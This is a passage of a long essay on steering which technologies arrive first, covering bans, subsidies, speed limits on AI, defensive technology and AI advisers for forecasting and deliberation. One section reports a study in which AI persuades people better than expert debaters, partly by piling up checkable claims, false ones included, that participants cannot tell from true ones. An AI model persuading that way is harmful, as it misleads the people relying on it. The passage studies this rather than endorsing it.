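One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. Beckstead found that his conclusion about AI depended heavily on quantities that are very hard to estimate, and anyone who wants a particular answer can choose values that produce it.

Using ranges makes the assessment harder, but it can also show how to improve the project. Suppose the funder believes only that the flaw finder saves defenders between $20 million and $60 million a month, that attackers do between $30 million and $90 million of damage a month, and that the grant brings the program forward by between one and six months. If defenders get the program two months before attackers, the result could be anything from −$240 million to +$240 million, so the funder can't tell whether the grant would do more good than harm. But if the team withholds the program from attackers until somebody else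 releases one, the same ranges give between +$20 million and +$360 million. The result is now positive throughout the ranges, even though the funder has no new information, so the funder can concentrate on leaks and on the possible effect on general AI.

Outside reviewers help most when they know things the applicants don't. The 2019 meeting had many experts on building cells but none on how bodies fight infection. Reviewers matter even more when many funders could each go ahead alone. If ten funders independently assess a harmful project and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pay for it. A funder that learns that nine others have refused should ask them why before going ahead.

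Repeated review lets a funder act on a rough estimate without being committed to it. The funder might provide half the money at first, and the rest only if defenders fix as many serious flaws in the first month as the team forecast. The National Academies summary recommends something similar for mirror biology: clear technical milestones at which work stops while people consider the evidence. Milestones are useless if nobody has the authority to stop the work, or if the work produces a dangerous result before the next review.

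A funder should decline a project if it could plausibly cause a permanent catastrophe and a safer project offers most of the same benefit, as with mirror bacteria. It should usually also decline if the work might bring general AI much closer and the applicants won't change it. The effect could turn out to be good, as in Beckstead's illustration, but declining is easier to reverse, since the funder can still approve the project next year and no one can retract a method once people have learned it.

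Few projects are like that. If attackers won't get a flaw finder any sooner, refusing it costs defenders $40 million for every month of delay, so waiting for certainty does harm too. Beckstead presumed by default that technological development is good, which seems reasonable for a project that its backers can still stop and whose worst plausible result is modest.

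## Can anyone change which technologies come first?

Funders could probably stop the development of mirror bacteria by refusing to pay for it, but sceptics doubt that this would work for anything people badly want. They argue that if a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will build it, and a ban mostly affects who builds it.

In a strong form of this idea, Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Anders Sandberg discusses this "technology completion conjecture" in *Differential Technology Development* and finds it worrying because some of those capabilities might end civilisation.

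The conjecture doesn't cover timing, however. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and nobody finished building one until 1991. Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. A delay of more than 160 years is consistent with the claim that the machine was bound to appear eventually.

This is why Bostrom could doubt in 2002 that bans would hold forever and still recommend changing the order in which technologies arrive. He mainly doubted that a ban could prevent every violation. He accepted that imperfect regulation may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do limited damage, but a single release of self-replicating nanobots into the wild could destroy humanity.

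Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. The locks on his house wouldn't stop a determined burglar, but he is still better off with them. This holds even for the nanobots, as long as a defence is on its way. Suppose a defence is ten years away, and the chance that somebody builds the nanobots in any given year is 30 per cent without a ban and 5 per cent with one. The ban then raises the chance that the defence comes first from about 3 per cent to 60 per cent. If no defence ever came, the same ban would almost certainly fail within a century.

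Nielsen finds it plausible that a non-legal barrier, public opposition, stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them so expensive to develop that nobody explored them. One could reply that those technologies then had no great commercial potential, so they aren't counterexamples to Bostrom's claim. Nielsen answers that a technology's commercial potential isn't fixed, because public feeling can change it. He leaves open whether the delay did any good.

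People can choose the order of two technologies only if neither depends on the other. Telescopes required clear glass, and Emanuel Swedenborg already recognized in 1714 that heavy flying machines would need an engine with enough power for its weight. But Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics in the New World.

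AI safety may be hard to develop first because some of it may depend on the stronger AI systems it is supposed to precede. AI companies often say they have to build stronger systems to learn how to align them, meaning to make them pursue goals that people want. Nielsen accepts this for the usual, technical sense of alignment, but he thinks building those systems is also likely to be destabilising, because it leads to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

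### One ban that held and one that leaked

In October 1995 a United Nations conference adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, and it came into force in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first time since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Sandberg reports broad support for the protocol and little interest in the weapons, which is probably the main reason it has held. But some armed forces have developed lasers that dazzle people instead of blinding them, which may partly get round the protocol.

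The US government was much less successful in the 1990s, when it used export controls to try to keep advanced encryption from spreading abroad, fearing that criminals and hostile states would use it. The controls largely failed because encryption is only a set of instructions, which anyone can copy and send across a border, and because worldwide trade over the internet was growing quickly.

From these and about a dozen other cases, Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties have a say. For example, in 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that harms human embryos, but private funders and individual states kept stem-cell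 research going. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective.

He also finds that bans affect research and business more than they affect the technology itself. Scientists mostly work in the open and need grants, and companies fear lawsuits, whereas drug smugglers are already breaking the law. The delays can outlast the ban. Since 1952, US law has let the government keep patents secret if publishing them would harm national security. The government has used this power on a method of enriching uranium with lasers, the kind of technique Bostrom would like people not to develop. Secrecy orders reduced later inventions based on the hidden ones, even after officials lifted the orders.

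These patterns come from well-known examples rather than a systematic sample, and the examples probably lean towards failure, because a ban that works very well leaves less to remember than a fiasco like Prohibition. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reaches conclusions that only partly overlap with Sandberg's. It finds that societies have managed risks better when they understood what causes the harm, when they could build precaution into equipment and bureaucratic routine, and when the danger came from scientific research rather than a technology already in use. Mirror bacteria fit the last description well.

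AI resembles both the lasers and the encryption. Training a leading model takes huge data centres full of advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing patterns on those chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous, and he thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. But a trained model is a file, which can cross a border as easily as encryption code did. Governments therefore have much more power over who trains the first system of a given strength than over who eventually uses one. They also face the conditions that Sandberg associates with failure, since almost everyone wants AI and many governments and companies have a say.

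### How one technology makes another safer

Bostrom recommended speeding up helpful technologies as well as holding back harmful ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives more attention to how technologies affect one another, and sorts the helpful ones into safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

A safety technology, such as carbon capture on a coal-fired power station, changes the risky technology itself. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine against a virus, leaves the risky one as it is and reduces the damage. A substitute does the same job with less danger, so people no longer need the original. For example, biologists have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves from animal to animal, but a vaccine delivered without a live virus could protect the same animals at less risk.

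Sandbrink and colleagues say that the approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change how soon it arrives. They find that both are "sometimes viable". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, renames the approach but keeps that modest verdict.

A technology's dangers are easiest to foresee when they follow from its defining feature. Physicists could tell long before 1945 that a nuclear weapon would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. It also helps if a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, since people can then watch its early effects. Without these advantages, even experts with every reason to be careful can misjudge how a technology will be used. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces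 scatter radar waves. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft.

Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, the most famous examples of speeding up technology, brought their goals forward by a decade or more. But each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was partly motivated by fear of a rival, so they are poor models for protective work.

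Solar power is a better example. Governments and researchers supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete, first because they worried about running out of fossil fuels and later because of pollution and climate change. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped. This allowed early support to change the order of events. Suppose solar electricity starts at four times the price of coal power. It needs a little over six doublings to catch up. If the total doubles every four years without subsidies and every two years with them, subsidies let solar match coal's price in about 12 years instead of about 25, without a ban on coal.

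The method has limits. Sandberg warns that price curves like this one have several causes, and that they may look more reliable than they are because people study the technologies that succeeded. Solar panels also came long after coal, but an earlier version of the Sandbrink paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), argues that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is true of a danger that builds up slowly, but much less true of one that could cause its worst harm in the first month.

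A kilowatt-hour is also the same whether it comes from a solar panel or a power station, so buyers lose nothing by switching. It is hard to think of a similar substitute for general AI. A program that only designs drugs may be a safer way to get new drugs, but the appeal of general AI is that one system does nearly everything.

Inventing a protection doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it properly. In the 1960s American engineers developed locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Officers resented the locks, the armed forces took years to install them fully, and, according to some reports, the codes were deliberately set to all zeros.

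### Who pays for safety?

Some industries put protection first without planning to. The de Havilland Comet was the world's first commercial jet airliner, and according to Nielsen, three crashed in the first year. The Comet never really recovered. Other manufacturers studied what went wrong and soon learned to build much safer aircraft.

Nielsen calls this process the "safety loop". Passengers bear the danger themselves, cannot overlook a crash, and can refuse to fly, so a manufacturer that neglects safety loses money quickly. He describes capitalism here as a "safety amplifier". Airlines are still criticized for every fault, including ones that hurt nobody. Carmakers are criticized less, and cars are much more dangerous.

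The loop is weak when the harm falls on strangers, comes years later, is hard to measure or is spread thinly over everyone. Refrigerators show the loop both working and failing. Early ones used ammonia, which could poison the household. Manufacturers replaced it with chemicals called CFCs, and Nielsen counts this as a case where the market worked well. But CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer. Buyers couldn't have noticed this harm at home, and it took governments to deal with it.

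AI products can harm both their users and other people. A company whose assistant gives bad legal advice will hear from its customers and has good reason to fix the problem. If the same assistant helps a stranger design a pathogen, the customers may still be satisfied. We should therefore expect companies to make AI dependable for its users well before they make it safe for everyone else, unless somebody changes which harms they have to pay for.

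Nielsen suggests that societies have been doing this more since about 1970. Lead in petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT all came into use with little resistance, but new products in many fields now face much tougher regulation. He thinks this may be one reason economic growth has slowed, and sees the change as the start of a "Great Realignment" in which people give up some growth to control risk better. The slowdown also fits a rival explanation he mentions, from the economist Robert Gordon, that the most important inventions can be made only once and most of them came between 1870 and 1970.

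### Is it enough to build defences?

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that people should speed up defensive technology, an idea he calls "d/acc". According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin thinks the three belong together, because people have less reason to attack one another in a society with good defences and no single centre of power. The idea has attracted money. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin about it, reported that the company-builder Entrepreneur First had started a programme for founders working on defensive technology.

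Speeding up defensive technologies is politically easier than delaying dangerous ones. Researchers resist cuts to their field but welcome new grants, and they tend to move into fields that have funding. Speeding up defences also leaves people free to invent things. If a dangerous technology is ten years away and the defence against it is fourteen years away, the world faces four years without protection. Delaying the danger or speeding up the defence by four years would close that gap, but only speeding up the defence lets people have the benefits of the dangerous technology on time.

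Speeding up defensive technology works only if a defence exists and money can bring it forward. In Sandberg's view, the best candidates act directly on the problem, build on an existing technical core, and belong to neglected, unglamorous fields. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers fits these criteria well. Quantum computers powerful enough to break nearly all of today's encryption don't exist yet, but everybody can foresee the problem, and government agencies and companies are already preparing replacements. Nobody can describe a defence against a hostile superintelligence in nearly as much detail.

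In January 2025 Buterin himself proposed measures to slow AI down. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports that he called for legal liability for AI users, deployers and developers, and for a way to pause AI hardware worldwide that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

Liability would strengthen Nielsen's safety loop by making someone who could have prevented a stranger's injury pay for it. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters, which matter most here. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million, a hundredth of the expected damage.

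The hardware pause is a much stronger measure. Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 90 per cent cut in computing power would take the largest training runs back about a year and a half if they shrank in proportion, and a 99 per cent cut would take them back about three years. Developers would keep what they had learned about algorithms, so even the larger cut would undo less than three years of progress in AI. The computing power would come back as soon as the pause ended.

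Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, objects to the usual reason for advancing defences, which is that stopping dangerous technologies may be too difficult. He thinks most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them safely rather than stop them. In his view, technology creates safety when people make safety a goal, and probably creates risk by default when they pursue power, speed or abundance.

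Crawford admits that people have done this badly. When X-rays were new, people panicked about men seeing through women's clothes, and nobody worried about burns or cancer. Alexander Fleming foresaw that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed them for years. People usually fix a danger only after it has killed someone, and Crawford accepts that waiting won't work for a danger that could kill everyone.

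Crawford is right that slowing everything down is a poor way to make one technology safe. But having a technology safely sometimes means having it later. An airline can't fly a new jet until the regulator has approved it, even if everyone wants the jet. If people don't yet know how to make an AI system safe, Crawford's goal requires delaying the system until they do.

### One optimist is enough

A shared decision to hold back can fail even if everybody involved means well, a problem Sandberg calls the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can do something that affects the whole world, whether it happens depends on the person who thinks best of it, who is likely to have overestimated it most. As with the ten funders assessing a harmful project, the danger grows with the number of decision-makers. If fifty developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the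 chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent.

If ten such developers agreed to follow a majority vote, and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall from 65 per cent to about 1 in 7,000. In practice, they read the same arguments and face the same temptations, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. A vote also wouldn't stop a developer who has different goals from the others or won't accept the result.

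Sandberg points out that the curse becomes a blessing for protective work. If nine funders out of ten fail to see the value of a new vaccine, the tenth can still pay for it. Speeding up defence therefore has an advantage over slowing down danger, because it needs only one willing funder instead of everyone's cooperation. However, the tenth funder may also be the only one who has mistaken a dangerous project for a defensive one, so the advantage depends on people telling the two apart.

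The same problem limits what one company can achieve by pausing its own work. Suppose the leading AI company is due to finish a new model in June and a rival is due to finish an equally capable one in July. If only the leader pauses for three months, the rival's model still arrives in July, so the world gets its first such model only one month late. If the rival also pauses for three months, and nobody else is close, the first such model arrives in September, three months late.

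A pause can be worthwhile even if it delays the world by very little. The leading company might use the three months to fix a serious fault, and its rival might copy the fix. But this depends on safety work continuing while capability work stops. If the company stops both, it only delays them, which is the reverse of the uniform acceleration Ord describes, applied to one company.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

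Pauses are also crude because they treat a technology as either moving or stopped. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a rule that lets a technology grow but limits how fast. Their model starts from the two ways people find out whether a technology is dangerous.

People can learn by doing, since a system used by a million people reveals faults that a test on a hundred would miss. They can also learn by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear and outside research continues in the meantime. In the model, learning by doing is risky because a company can stop expanding a technology but can't reverse the expansion that has already happened. Waiting avoids that risk but postpones the benefits.

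In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. The further it spreads, the more society gains if it is good or loses if it is bad. A company decides how fast to expand. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing than society to take risks, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

A simple example shows why such a company needs a limit. Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being good. At full scale, it brings society a benefit of 10 a year if it is good and a harm of 30 a year if it is bad. The world lasts two years, and the company gets all of the benefit but bears only a third of the harm. A trial at a tenth of full scale would show by the end of the first year whether the technology is good or bad.

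| | Value to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Trial for a year, then full scale if it is good | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| No use at all | 0 | 0 |

Society does best with the trial, but the company would rather go to full scale immediately. A regulator can solve this by capping the technology at a tenth of full scale in the first year and lifting the cap only if the results are good. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. The company can choose any scale up to the cap without paying a tax.

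The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, with only its current knowledge. The first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company secretly knows and however much it likes risk.

The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by steering the technology itself, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, society never does worse than this under the cap. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it must have seen bad news or expect to learn something by waiting. A company keener on risk than society would hold back only when that was good for society too. In the example, a company that privately knew from the start whether the technology was good would stay out if it was bad, and society's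 expected gain would rise from 7.6 to 8.8.

However, if the technology is good and the company already knows it, the cap that provides this guarantee reduces society's gain over the two years from 20 to 11. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap is the best protection against the worst case, not that it is the best policy on average.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A company might rush ahead or hold back to influence what the regulator does next, and a regulator might regret an earlier promise once circumstances change. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology can grow only in a finite number of steps, then among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace. It therefore works even if nobody believes the regulator's promises.

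The model can also account for people using the wait to build institutions and find technical fixes. In this version, a bad technology has some chance of becoming good in each period, and that chance is no higher at large scale than at small scale. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, with the cap set to allow for the time that repairs take.

All of this assumes a single regulator that can see how far a technology has spread and can enforce an absolute limit. That is a large assumption for AI. The model has only one company and no rival country where it could move. The regulator also has to know how much society would gain or lose, and has to estimate at the start the probability that the technology is bad. Forecasters' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of ten or more. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that there are still open questions about where the limits should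 be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them.

They are also unenthusiastic about the best-known attempt to slow AI so far, the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. With hindsight they think it was premature, because by the time they wrote, more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without doing significant harm. An adaptive limit might well have let those systems go ahead. But as with engineered viruses, a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk was small.

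More recent appeals focus more on gaining the ability to slow down than on stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, in which he calls for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Clark reported that AI company employees had appealed to the US government, in effect asking for the regulator that the model assumes exists.

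## Can wisdom be speeded up, and does everyone gain from it?

Even a regulator with the power to slow AI down would need good judgement about when to do so and enough public support to act. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests several ways to improve both, some of which would take effect much faster than others.

He hopes a liberal-arts education will teach more people about human values and cooperation through the social sciences and humanities, and clear thinking through the hard sciences. But someone who starts university at eighteen will probably be over forty before running a ministry or a large company, so if general AI arrives in ten years, the people in charge will have finished their education long before. Public lectures and popular websites can reach those people sooner, but probably change each person less.

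Philosophical reflection could work faster, because one person's idea can change what many others do. For example, the idea that software might suffer can affect a company's policy as soon as a few of its managers take it seriously. Tomasik wants more people to ask which futures they want to avoid, how much of the future anyone can control, and how to guard against overconfidence.

Carl Shulman suggested improving forecasting and public decision-making through forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts" that would judge disputed claims. These could warn officials of a danger in time to act. Tomasik is less sure about them, partly because they would also speed up technology and armed forces might use them. He also thinks they are less likely than philosophy to make people compassionate.

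International institutions for cooperation on AI could help even if nobody became kinder. If rivals can check that everyone is keeping to an agreement, each has less reason to race.

Tomasik guesses that direct work on AI does more good per dollar than encouraging people in general to reflect, but he doubts that it does vastly more. He argues that everything in society affects everything else, and that more thoughtful people are more likely to discover which problems matter most. This shows that general reflection has some value for AI, but not how much. If only one in a thousand of the people a general campaign reaches ever influences AI, the campaign has to cost a thousandth as much per person to compete with one aimed at AI developers.

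He admits that much of this sounds like a graduation speech, and that competition and power politics drive most of the future. But he points out that the founders of the major religions had an immense effect that was not inevitable. However, many other preachers had hardly any effect, and few founders could have foreseen what their followers would do.

### Intelligence before character

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that it could be dangerous to use drugs and genetic engineering to make people more intelligent before making them more moral. Smarter people would speed up science, they reasoned, which would give a wicked minority better means of mass destruction. They therefore wanted any research on cognitive enhancement to be accompanied by research on moral enhancement, meaning biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They thought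 moral enhancement was probably distant, and saw this as a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. They granted that there were also reasons to support it, and did not try to decide which side was stronger.

An example with invented numbers shows why a minority could matter. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 10,000 people have the skill, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them is willing. If enhancement gives a million people the skill, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, moral enhancement would have to reform 99 per cent of the potential killers, who are the people least likely to volunteer.

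A compulsory programme might reach them, but the philosopher John Harris objected that moral enhancement would threaten freedom. According to *Better living through chemistry* (2013), Savulescu and Persson answered that making people more altruistic or just would not threaten freedom, and that some uses might even promote autonomy. That answer doesn't address the danger of a government deciding what counts as good character. Nor has anyone shown that the suggested drugs, such as oxytocin and some antidepressants, could reform a would-be mass murderer.

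Other critics deny that intelligence and morality can be improved separately. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that Persson and Savulescu's case relies on treating them as distinct aims. People need intelligence to foresee whom their actions will hurt or to notice that they are making an exception for themselves. Harris goes further and thinks cognitive enhancement is largely enough to make people behave better, but people often know what is right and still don't do it.

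Fenton (2010) points out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that moral enhancement would have to come from science. If people hold science back because it is dangerous, they also delay the moral progress that is supposed to save them.

These replies are strongest when ordinary, well-meaning decision-makers misjudge the consequences of their actions. They are much weaker against someone who wants to kill, because intelligence only makes that person's attack more likely to succeed. AI poses both dangers. Competing developers might misjudge a risk that none of them wants to take, and a single user might want help making a virus. Neither danger requires a pill, because language models already give people new abilities without changing their characters.

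### AI as an adviser

AI might also supply some of the wisdom people need to handle it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up AI applications that would reduce existential risk. Some would help people understand their situation, by forecasting events or checking facts. Others would help them cooperate. For example, an AI could search for a deal between rivals without revealing either side's secrets, or inspect weapons sites without leaking what it saw. A third group would address particular dangers, for example by automating safety research or screening orders for synthetic viruses.

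Forethought expects companies to build most profitable tools soon after they become feasible, so outside help might bring those forward by only weeks or months. It might bring tools with few paying customers forward by years. Supporters could collect examples of good work to train a system on, design tests for it, persuade AI companies to give it computing power, or make it easier to use. Even a few months could matter if they let automated safety research arrive before automated capabilities research. Forethought thinks that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

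It also warns that these tools could do harm. A small clique might use coordination tools to seize power. A tool that makes promises credible also makes threats credible, so it might start a race to extort others. People might also use it to permanently commit to a choice before they are wise enough to choose well.

Philosophy is the hardest kind of wisdom to automate. Forethought hopes that AI could help people reflect on moral questions, or tackle hard questions itself, and so prevent subtle but catastrophic moral errors. However, its methods for speeding up a tool depend heavily on examples and grading, and nobody has a verified set of correct answers in ethics. Developers could test whether a system finds errors that they have planted in an argument. That would show that it can criticise arguments, but not that it can identify the true moral theory. If they trained it to produce answers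 that philosophers rate highly, it might only learn to sound convincing to philosophers.

People also need time to absorb good advice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times as fast, so that it lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if forced to decide within a day. The paper recommends building tools for collective decisions now, so that they are in wide use before AI speeds everything up.

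### How well does AI forecast?

Forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to measure, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Some early claims that AI had matched the best humans relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that such tests are error-prone because information about the outcome can leak into the system.

ForecastBench avoids this by asking about the future. Some questions concern data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that one system's accuracy on it was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters', but called the benchmark relatively easy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind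 were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone, although they normally work in teams and update often. The institute itself says that its statistical method for bridging the gap becomes less reliable with time. An earlier model's forecasts also correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so they told people little they couldn't have looked up.

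The forecasting platform Metaculus uses fresh human predictions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
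| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so most bots are much worse than the best ones. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

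The best systems are therefore roughly level with very good human forecasters on short-term questions. Decisions about which technology to speed up need other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about cause. For example, a recession may be more likely if the opposition wins an election, but only because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already failing. Researchers are studying this problem with a strategy game that they can replay with a single change.

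Nobody has yet been able to check long-term forecasts made by AI, and AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. So AI forecasts are least proven on the questions that matter most for this purpose.

A forecast also helps only if someone uses it well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that using forecasts well may now be harder than making accurate ones. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen says that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers, and worries that Russia or China may have better systems. A rival company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. So Tomasik's worry about who would use better decision tools was reasonable. The demand from hedge funds also suggests that charitable money would make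 more difference to tools for verifying treaties, which have few customers, than to forecasting tools.

### Agreement and persuasion

Deliberation is harder to score than forecasting. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

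1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice voting method picks the winners.
4. The members vote on the winning statements and criticise the one they prefer, and the system revises it.

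One question took about fifteen minutes. Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. The first statements gave majority and minority views roughly proportional weight, but the revised ones gave the minority too much. Several of the system's builders also wrote this account of it.

Later work is less encouraging. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which 527 Americans argued for or against their own view on a contested issue, either with a chatbot or in an essay written alone. It concludes that AI dialogue is no "silver bullet" against polarisation and that its effect depends on how the exercise is designed. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

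Even when an AI brings people closer together, they may agree on something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily AI can move opinions. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

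The debaters moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a human. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

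Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and many people would ignore such a conversation outside a study.

The explanation is more worrying than the size of the effect. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

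One way to tell whether an AI adviser is helping people reason or persuading them is to change its instructions. Suppose people start at 50 on the scale. If the AI moves them to 62 when told to argue for a policy and to 38 when told to argue against it, its instructions determine what they believe. If they end up near 57 either way, the evidence probably had more influence. This test can't detect an error that the AI makes on both sides, so it still helps to compare the AI's claims with facts that people can check independently.

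Designers can also make an AI that supplies fewer claims. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants talked to an AI that prompted them to reflect before a three-person discussion. If they asked it for facts, it told them to search for themselves. Such an AI is much less able to overwhelm people with information, although its questions could still steer them.

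Education may give people some protection against AI persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), suggests that users' own abilities also matter when AI helps them forecast. If so, AI tools may add most to the wisdom of people who are already wise.

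### When everyone learns and somebody loses

Tomasik calls his project positive-sum, but in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk he admits that giving everyone more means to achieve their goals can leave some people worse off if those goals conflict.

He imagines two Stone Age tribes. One wants to leave the Earth in its natural state, and the other wants to develop it. As long as neither knows how to develop anything, the preservationists get their way. If both tribes become wiser, the developers might succeed, so the preservationists may lose even if they learn more than the developers do.

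Tomasik thinks this example is somewhat misleading, because wisdom also helps the tribes compromise. Without wisdom, the developers might start a war, and if they won, they would destroy what the preservationists value. If the tribes agree on modest development with safeguards for nature, both can expect to do better than they would by fighting.

An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this reply. Suppose the preservationists value an untouched Earth at 100 and a fully developed one at zero, and the developers have the opposite preferences. A war would be worth 40 to each tribe on average, after subtracting the damage it does, and a compromise would be worth 65. The preservationists gain 25 by cooperating instead of fighting, but they are still 35 worse off than when nobody could develop anything. They gain overall only if the new knowledge also brings something else they value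 at more than 35, such as medicine.

So cooperation answers the objection if the power to develop is coming anyway, because the alternative is then conflict. Tomasik believes advanced AI is coming unless a catastrophe happens first. Cooperation is a weaker answer for people who would have been content if nobody had ever gained the power.

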